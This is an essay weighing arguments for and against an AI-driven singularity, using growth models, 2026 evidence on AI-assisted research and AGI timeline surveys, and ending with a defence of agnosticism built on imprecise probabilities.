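In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument in steps that people can accept or reject separately. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

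1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will come soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will come soon after.

Together these premises imply that there will eventually be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers is much less committed to early dates than Good or Vinge were. Each premise also has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

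The first premise is roughly that people can and will build AGI. In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

Chalmers supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. But developers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train a system for longer, and most AI now comes from machine learning. To reject the premise, someone would have to hold that human intelligence is at or near a ceiling, or that we can build systems as intelligent as ourselves but no more intelligent. Either would be quite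 a coincidence, and AlphaZero kept improving at chess after it reached the human level.

The third premise is Good's argument again. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some amount, it should be able to create a system that is more intelligent than itself by at least that amount, and so on until the gains add up to AI++. The argument works only if the gains don't shrink.

### Do gains in ability stay proportionate?

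Chalmers calls the assumption that the gains don't shrink a proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The argument for an explosion depends on it. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. But if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain is only about 21% even after infinitely many generations.

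Chalmers thinks that a 10% increase in intelligence would, if anything, lead to a larger increase in the next generation. He points out that small differences in people's design abilities seem to lead to large differences in what they design. He contrasts Alan Turing, whose work contributed to the computer, with an average person, who would have designed "nothing of importance".

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that gains will remain proportionate through a long series of improvements. Thorstad also argues that using it this way confuses intelligence with the ability to design things, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Both objections seem right, so the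 example shows at most that the thesis may have held once.

But Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold for enough generations to reach AI++, in some type of system that people can build. He also shows that the argument doesn't depend on the notion of intelligence. It requires only an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science. If programs write better and better programs but never improve at curing diseases or running a government, there will be an explosion in programming but perhaps nothing that anyone would call a singularity.

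Chalmers divides the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles would keep a cognitive ability from amplifying itself, correlation obstacles would keep the gains from spreading to other abilities, and defeaters would keep anyone from using the ability. He considers defeaters the most serious, particularly the possibility that people or machines won't want to create more intelligent successors. Among the structural obstacles, he worries most about diminishing returns, and Thorstad's criticism focuses on the same problem.

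### Thorstad's five grounds for doubt

Thorstad argues that we have no good reason to expect machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He doesn't deny that machines could approach human intelligence, and he accepts for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" means something.

Thorstad begins by arguing that advocates of the singularity bear the burden of proof, because the growth in intelligence they predict would be extraordinary and so requires extraordinary evidence. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. By comparison, a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad thinks our credence in such growth should be low until advocates have strong evidence for it.

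The best reply is to defend a less extraordinary claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improving AI systems could still change enough in a short time to affect safety. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much easier to defend, although it says the strong version also deserves serious attention.

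In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad called the weak version "an entirely different claim" and accused its advocates of using the word "weak" to back out of what they had said. He is right that evidence for the weak version doesn't establish the strong one, but the weak version may be true regardless of what its advocates used to say. If AI went from the level of an average researcher to well beyond the best one in two years, that would be a small step by the standard of Bostrom's model, but it could still change the world a great deal.

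#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 because the industry made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity with enormous increases in spending and staff.

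Bostrom used the history of computer chips as evidence for an intelligence explosion. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he claimed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every eighteen months. If that were true, adding machines to the effort should make the doublings come faster. But the effort had been rising all along just to keep the pace steady.

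Thorstad adds that AI researchers would have the same problem as human ones, because the easy discoveries are already gone. This is true, but the chip industry also showed that enough extra effort can make up for harder problems. A company could copy an AI researcher as fast as it could supply the computers, whereas people take decades to raise and train. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which automated research can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, partly because progress in one research field helps others and partly because a richer economy can pay for more research.

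In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one of its authors imagined a machine that could duplicate a talented engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring engineers eventually has to take less able ones, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original, and the copies could work on different problems. A critic replied that a few copies would be very useful, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory" because they would all have the same blind spots. He thought that science depended on collaboration and fierce disagreement. The critic may well be right about a thousand identical Avas, but companies could train AI researchers in different ways, so his objection is stronger against the value of copying than against the value of automated research.

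#### Bottlenecks

A process can't go faster than its slowest essential part allows. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can go faster and the rest can't, so the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. He expects bottlenecks to limit AI self-improvement in the same way, because better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can suddenly build those a thousand times faster.

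Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list several bottlenecks in AI research. AI systems may lack the taste to choose good research questions, in which case people would still have to choose them. Research also requires experiments, which need computing power. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and 90% for experiments. An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person may just spend more of its time waiting for experimental results.

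Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as more AI agents work on a problem, they repeat one another more and waste more effort. It expects such frictions to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Although it doubts there will be an intelligence explosion, it still expects AI to bring "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

One reply is that the bottlenecks may ease as automation spreads. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, say in a note published by METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming. A bottleneck that limits growth may also still allow a large jump. If AI made research ten times faster before it reached one, a decade of progress would take a year. Thorstad's point is a strong objection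 to growth through many orders of magnitude, but a weaker one to a tenfold speedup.

#### Physical limits

Fourth, Thorstad argues that growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Packing them more densely takes more energy, which can overheat the chip. New chip factories also now cost billions of dollars. Self-improving AI would eventually face its own limits.

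Chalmers accepts that there are limits but thinks human intelligence is unlikely to be near them, because evolution would have had to reach or nearly reach the limit very recently. He also expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

Software can also improve without smaller transistors. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to match the basic text prediction of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They caution that progress in algorithms has so far depended on testing them on ever larger computers, so hardware limits may slow software progress as well. The laws of physics rule out infinite growth, but we can't tell from them whether growth will stop just above the human level or far beyond it.

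#### More computing power, modest gains

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The computing power used for chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling has grown exponentially, but performance has improved at best linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people believe.

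A problem with this argument is that it depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic: each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in a program's rating is therefore an exponential rise in its odds, and neither scale is the only correct measure of chess skill. Chalmers admits that his own argument has the same problem, since any argument that intelligence will explode on one scale will fail on some other.

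Improvements in AI can be measured by how much each one speeds up the research that leads to the next, rather than by scores. If a system with a slightly higher score doubles the speed of AI research, the small rise in score doesn't matter. Thorstad's examples show that progress has required a lot of resources, but they don't show how much faster research would go with AI that is better at it.

### A growth model

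A simple model brings most of this together. Cunningham and colleagues start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the ability of AI systems, or in their version algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train an equally good system. Let R be the amount of research effort. Apart from a constant, the model says that

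growth rate of A = Rᴸ / Aᴮ.

L measures the returns to research effort. If L is 1, doubling the effort doubles A's growth rate. If L is 0.5, doubling the effort makes A grow only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. B measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If B is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

If AI does all the research, research effort rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A then makes the growth rate proportional to A to the power L − B. L represents Good's feedback and B represents Thorstad's fishing pond, so as A rises, growth speeds up if L is greater than B and slows down if B is greater than L.

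Suppose that L is 1 and B is 0.8, so L − B is 0.2. When A doubles, research effort also doubles, but each unit of effort achieves only 57% as much because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth is therefore about 1.15 times as fast (2 × 0.57), and the next doubling takes 87% as long. If B is 1.2 instead, L − B is −0.2. Each doubling then slows growth to 87% of its previous rate, so the next one takes 1.15 times as long.

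The table shows how many years it would take to reach a given ability if the first doubling took one year.

| Growth in A | L − B = 0.2 | L − B = 0 | L − B = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (1 doubling) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| About 1 million times (20 doublings) | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Infinite | 7.7 | Never | Never |

In the left-hand column, the doubling times of 1, 0.87, 0.76 years and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.8706), or about 7.7 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it isn't a forecast of infinite ability. After about 125 doublings, the next would have to take less than a second, even though it would still require running experiments and training a new system. The assumptions that L and B stay constant and that effort can keep rising with ability would have failed long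 before then.

Thorstad gives an example of the same mistake: a well-known 1960 model extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth had been accelerating, but it slowed, and the United Nations has since projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion. When a model predicts infinity, we can infer that it will stop being accurate before the date it gives, but not how far growth will go first.

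A positive exponent can still lead to enormous changes while it lasts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI research more than others, and expect this to cause "growth spurts". For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress may accelerate while AI deals with such problems, then slow down when only problems it can't help with remain.

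Nobody knows L or B at all precisely. L − B is positive when the ratio L/B is above 1. The discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* includes an estimate of this ratio for software that solves linear-programming problems, a common type of optimisation. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so it is consistent with both growth that fizzles out and growth that accelerates. The estimate covers only one kind of software, and AI research may behave differently.

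### Evidence from AI research in 2026

The model assumes that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models to make the ratings. The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Even if Claude did a quarter of the work instantly, research would go only a third faster, because the other three-quarters would take as long as before.

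Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly 4. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these figures, also report that AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

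They use the productivity reports to estimate how strong the feedback is. They measure AI capabilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or computers if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the figure seems to have been around 9%. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

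Their threshold is easier to understand in terms of doublings. On the estimates they use, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Suppose research effort also has to double after each doubling to keep progress steady. If each point increases research effort by 9%, better AI increases it by only about half, so progress would slow down if nothing else changed. At 15% a point, research effort would roughly double, which is just enough to keep progress steady.

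AI can still progress rapidly below the threshold, because companies have been hiring more researchers every year and buying many more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. It also finds that when companies share improvements, AI research as a whole can amplify itself even if no single company's research does. So neither rapid progress nor the lack of a visible acceleration is very good evidence about whether a singularity is coming.

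Progress has not clearly accelerated lately. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, estimated that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its figures from September 2026 put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that rate, AI gains about 45 points in a little over three years, which is also what a thousandfold increase in algorithmic efficiency would add by the estimates above. The thousandfold growth in the table would thus be far less dramatic than it sounds, amounting to a few years of recent progress over a shorter or longer period. Systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than people might need much more.

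Some researchers expect the feedback to strengthen soon. More than twenty of them wrote in a paper that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, as Exame reported in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research, together with 5% automation of research in other fields, produces a singularity within six years. This is consistent with the 9% estimate, because that estimate is about today's partial automation. The economist Basil Halperin co-authored both papers.

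But the 9% estimate is shaky. It relies on people's own reports of how much AI helps them, and these vary by more than the difference between 9% and 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI for research. The two people who wrote METR's note call the calibration "very loose" and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

### Scepticism or agnosticism?

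There is a good case for scepticism about the singularity Thorstad attacks, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. L − B would have to stay positive through a very long series of doublings, even as ideas got harder to find and new bottlenecks kept appearing. Chalmers's example of Turing gives little reason to expect that, and *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* defends self-improvement but not the most extreme version. The measurements so far also support scepticism about the more modest claim that AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration.

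It is harder to justify scepticism about an acceleration that starts in the next decade or two and lasts long enough to cause a radical break. Thorstad gives good reasons to think that growth will eventually slow, which hardly anyone denies, but we can't infer from them when it will. If growth slows once AI is slightly better than the best researchers, there may be no singularity. If it slows only after another few decades' worth of progress has happened in five years, there probably will be one.

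Thorstad's burden of proof doesn't settle this either. If advocates haven't shown that such an acceleration will happen, we shouldn't believe that it will. But calling it very improbable would require evidence that the feedback will stay below the threshold, or that the acceleration would soon run out or never spread beyond AI research. The best current estimate of the feedback is a little over half the threshold, and that estimate is rising and very uncertain.

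Agnosticism therefore seems the better attitude to this more limited kind of singularity. Someone might have a credence below 0.01 that AI will become a thousand times more intelligent than people within two years of the first AGI, and a credence anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 that AGI will lead to some radical break within twenty years. Better data could narrow that range. If AI came to lead most AI research and each new point on the index still raised productivity by only 9%, the agnostic should move towards scepticism. If the figure rose well above 15% and stayed there, she should begin to expect an acceleration, though she could still doubt that it would last.

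## Arguments for suspending judgement

Agnostics can accept that there is evidence about AGI and still argue that it fits a wide range of probabilities. On this view, anyone who narrows the range to one number is adding assumptions that other informed people could reasonably reject. Forecasts of AGI usually give a single year, which makes them look like measurements even though they depend on such assumptions.

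### Two questions, seventy years apart

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeatedly surveys AI researchers. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, first published in 2024. That paper is the source of the two dates mentioned earlier, which are hard to reconcile.

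One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both were about feasibility, not adoption by employers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

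An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. If so, all occupations should be at least as likely to be automated by 2047 as all tasks. Yet the respondents gave only a 10% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2037.

The participants didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because AI Impacts put the task question to some of them and the occupation question to others. But it assigned the questions at random, to 1,714 and 774 people respectively, and chance is unlikely to explain a 69-year gap between groups that large. Grace and her co-authors don't know what caused the gap, but they point out that only the task group read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers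 would be automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may have reminded them of difficulties that people overlook when asked about "every task".

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Answers given as probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while answers given in years put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. As Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, that date also depends on which curves the analysts fit and how they combine them.

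AI Impacts published its next survey round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the year by which respondents gave AI even odds of being able to do all tasks moved to 2042, and the equivalent year for all occupations moved to 2098.

| Year of survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
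|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed but is still longer than most careers. The newest figures also have weaknesses. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% of recipients replied, which left 1,580 respondents after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, since these companies now publish less. None of the respondents had seen the systems of 2025 or 2026.

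Forecast dates have moved a lot, though not always in the same direction. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissue of a survey from 2012 and 2013, found that respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by a date between about 2040 and 2050. A few years later, AI Impacts' respondents put that date in the 2060s, but they now put it in the 2040s.

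The format of a question can affect answers much more when people estimate small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction, the median answer was 5% in one format and about 1 in 15 million in another, a difference of a factor of 750,000. Credences about AGI can't differ by that much unless someone considers AGI nearly impossible, but the result shows that a stated probability may have little to do with any settled opinion.

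This doesn't prove that the evidence about AGI is useless. People's guesses about the length of a river also depend on how someone asks, but a surveyor can measure the river, whereas nobody can measure the date of AGI in advance. A respondent who noticed that her answers about tasks and occupations conflicted would have to change one of them. The survey gives her no reason to prefer the earlier date or the later one, so she should give a range that includes both.

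### Forecasters who know the subject well

Survey respondents may spend only a minute or two on each question. People who forecast AI for a living have thought about it for much longer, and they also disagree with one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050. Its superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. The institute's standard for AGI is demanding, since AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

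These dates are also conditional. The experts first gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, and their median year of 2050 is conditional on that happening. Someone who held both median views would have a credence of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in AGI by 2050, and would not reach even odds until later.

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, gives much earlier dates. In July 2026 its forecasts were October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) reported that the site's median forecast for the first general system was 2031 in December 2024. The forecast had therefore moved later during a year and a half of rapid progress in AI.

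The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. By the time the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's own median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

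In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the group's forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, a system that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without.

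In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from OpenAI and Google about the work AI does inside those companies. The length of the research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. METR's report covered only Anthropic, for which Naam had little data, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

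Part of the disagreement is about milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi complains that people who argue about "timelines" are often talking about different things. A superhuman AI researcher might be unable to learn nursing or run a hospital, so someone could expect one in 2027 and still agree with the panel about AGI. But people also disagree about when the same milestone will arrive. Lifland and his colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, whereas thezvi, who shares most of their worries, puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

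The models behind the forecasts also depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. They add that people strongly disagree about whether the growth of time horizons will speed up, and that this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions".

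Suppose the time horizon now doubles every four months and has to become about a thousand times longer, which takes ten doublings. If the doubling time stays the same, this will take 40 months. It will take 26 months if each doubling is 10% faster than the last, and 64 if each takes 10% longer. A few noisy measurements can't reliably distinguish these cases, yet the resulting dates differ by more than three years. The forecast also depends on whether a thousandfold increase is the right target.

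A few months of evidence can move a careful forecaster's median by more than a year, so other people have little reason to treat that median as a firm number. This is not a fault in the forecasters, who are supposed to respond to evidence. One group may also be better at forecasting than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute itself thinks recent test results show its median expert substantially underestimating progress. But nobody has a record of predicting when AGI will arrive, and a good record on next year's test scores doesn't guarantee that skill.

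### What should AGI be compared with?

AGI has no obvious reference class, meaning a group of similar cases in which to count how often something happened. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate how likely a 25-year-old driver is to have an accident because it has records of many other 25-year-old drivers.

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer counts past cases, and an astronomer estimating the chance of an asteroid strike can also use a well-tested physical theory. A forecaster with neither has only personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government should treat as a measurement. They are writing about human extinction caused by AI, but forecasts of when AGI will arrive have much the same problem, because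 nobody has built an AGI and there is no accepted theory of what it would take to build one.

Suppose we count anyway, treating each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or doesn't. If we assume, as we did for the bent coin, that every bias is equally likely, then after n failures the chance of no success in the next m trials is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Counting from the 1956 conference that gave AI research its name, 70 years had passed without AGI by 2026. The chance of another 14 years without it, up to 2040, is 71/85, so the probability that AGI arrives by then is about 0.16.

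But someone might object that most of those years are irrelevant because computers were so weak. If we count only from 2018, when OpenAI released its first GPT language model, there have been 8 failures. The chance of another 14 is then 9/23, and the probability of AGI by 2040 is about 0.61. The two calculations differ only in when the counting starts, and the rule doesn't specify a starting date.

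Fisher and Severini argue that disputes of this kind are mostly not technical. An expert on neural networks knows how present systems work, but has no special knowledge of how technologies develop over a century or whether AGI will resemble what exists now. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as saying that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in mood rather than on technical points, and that he is "mildly depressed". Hinton was talking about whether AI will be good or bad for us, but a forecaster's temperament could also affect which years she counts.

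The lack of a clear reference class for AGI is a good reason to give a wide range in a forecast, but not to refuse to forecast. Every event belongs to many reference classes. A driver may also be a teacher, a cyclist and the owner of a red car, and insurers can still set premiums because they can find out which of these facts predict accidents. AGI forecasters can do a little of the same. They can't test a forecast for 2040 yet, but they can check what it implies about 2027. The lack of a clear reference class doesn't support confident scepticism either, because a forecast of "not this century" also needs a class of cases in which such things rarely happen.

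### Betting odds

Many philosophers and statisticians think a rational person always has precise credences, whether or not she can state them. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed this approach in the 1920s and 1930s, measured belief by betting. On this view, if a ticket pays $1 when AGI arrives by 2040, there must be some price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell it. That price is her credence, and an agnostic who claims not to have one hasn't thought hard enough.

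The agnostic described earlier, whose credence in AGI by 2040 ranges from 0.05 to 0.6, would neither buy nor sell the ticket at prices between 5 and 60 cents. So people can behave sensibly without having a single price at which they would either buy or sell. Currency dealers also buy at one price and sell at a higher one, though they do so partly for profit.

The philosopher Adam Elga made a better case for precise credences in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Adapted to AGI, his argument begins with someone offering the agnostic a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2040. Her credence in that ranges from 0.05 to 0.6, so she may decline. He then offers her a second ticket, at the same price, that pays $1 if AGI does *not* arrive by 2040. Her credence in that ranges from 0.4 to 0.95, so she may decline again. But the two tickets together would have cost 90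 cents and paid exactly $1 whatever happened, so she has turned down a certain profit of 10 cents. A person with a precise credence would never decline both, because she would buy the first ticket if her credence in AGI by 2040 were above 0.45 and the second if it were below 0.55, and every number satisfies at least one of these conditions.

If the agnostic doesn't know that the second offer is coming, she hasn't turned down a sure gain, since each ticket alone is a gamble. If she does know, she should plan to buy both, because the pair is worth $1 at every credence in her range. Owning the first ticket can reasonably change her attitude to the second. Elga would ask why it should, but it is no stranger than wanting a right shoe more when one already has the left. His argument shows that an agnostic has to consider her choices together, but not that she has a precise credence after all.

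The Bayesian can also make her take one side of the bet at 45 cents. She will then choose, perhaps by tossing a coin. We would learn which side she chose under pressure, but not whether the evidence supports a credence above or below 0.45.

### Is AGI like Russell's teapot?

Another objection is that agnosticism concedes too much. In his 1952 essay *Is There a God?*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small to be seen through any telescope, orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody at the time could have disproved this, but it would have been absurd to suspend judgement. Russell thought that the failure to disprove a claim is no reason to take it seriously when nothing supports it, and a sceptic might say the same about AGI.

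Whether the comparison with Russell's teapot works depends on what we know about the claim besides that nobody has disproved it. We know how teapots are made, and that in 1952 nobody could put one into orbit around the sun, so the teapot starts with a tiny probability, and no later evidence raises it. By contrast, human brains already show that physical things can have general intelligence, and some of the world's richest companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build AGI.

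There is also direct evidence of progress. The paper mentioned earlier by more than twenty researchers, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that took seconds. It also reports that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete, and AI research is only a small part of what people do. The evidence is therefore mixed, which it could never be for a claim about an orbiting teapot.

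Few people who work on AI seem to dismiss AGI as they would Russell's teapot. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Only 3.9% said that AGI could not be built, while 22.3% thought it already existed and 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and given what happened in the larger surveys, the exact percentages deserve little weight. An agnostic who rejects expert predictions of when AGI will arrive can't rely on this survey for a date either, but she can use it to show that informed people find the claim worth arguing about.

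In 1950, when hardly any computers existed, AGI was perhaps close to Russell's teapot, something we should disbelieve in because there is no evidence for it. The comparison no longer holds, at least for AGI by a date such as 2040. Russell's argument is still useful against very specific claims, such as that AGI will arrive in the spring of 2029 and cure all diseases by the end of that year. Each added detail needs its own support, so someone can disbelieve such a claim and still be agnostic about AGI.

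### How an agnostic can learn

The remaining objection is the most serious for agnostics. If a person keeps saying, whatever happens, that the evidence doesn't settle the question, her agnosticism is no longer a response to evidence.

This really would happen to someone whose credence ranged all the way from 0 to 1. Evidence multiplies a person's odds, but odds of zero stay at zero whatever the multiplier, and a credence of 1 stays at 1 unless the claim ruled out the finding. Leaving out 0 and 1 themselves doesn't help. However strong the evidence, the range still contains a starting credence so close to 0 that it stays close to 0, and another so close to 1 that it barely falls. After any amount of ordinary evidence, the range is the same as before.

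The statistician Peter Walley proposed a remedy in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) for cases where the same kind of trial happens repeatedly. Suppose we toss the bent coin n times and get k heads. One way to represent an opinion held before the tosses is as a number of imaginary ones. If someone's opinion is worth s imaginary tosses, a share m of them heads, her credence that the next toss will be heads is

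(k + sm)/(n + s).

If s can be as large as we like, the imaginary tosses can always outweigh the real ones, and the range never narrows. Walley lets m be anything from 0 to 1 but fixes s, for example at 2. The lowest credence then has m = 0 and the highest has m = 1, so the range runs from

k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2).

Before the first toss, the range is 0/2 to 2/2, or 0 to 1, which seems right for someone who knows nothing. After 6 heads in 8 tosses it is 6/10 to 8/10, or 0.6 to 0.8. After n tosses its width is 2/(n + 2), so after 98 tosses it is 0.02. The person starts with no opinion about the coin and still learns from it. She has to accept the conventional choice of 2 for s, though. With s at 1 the range would narrow faster, and with s above 2 it would narrow more slowly.

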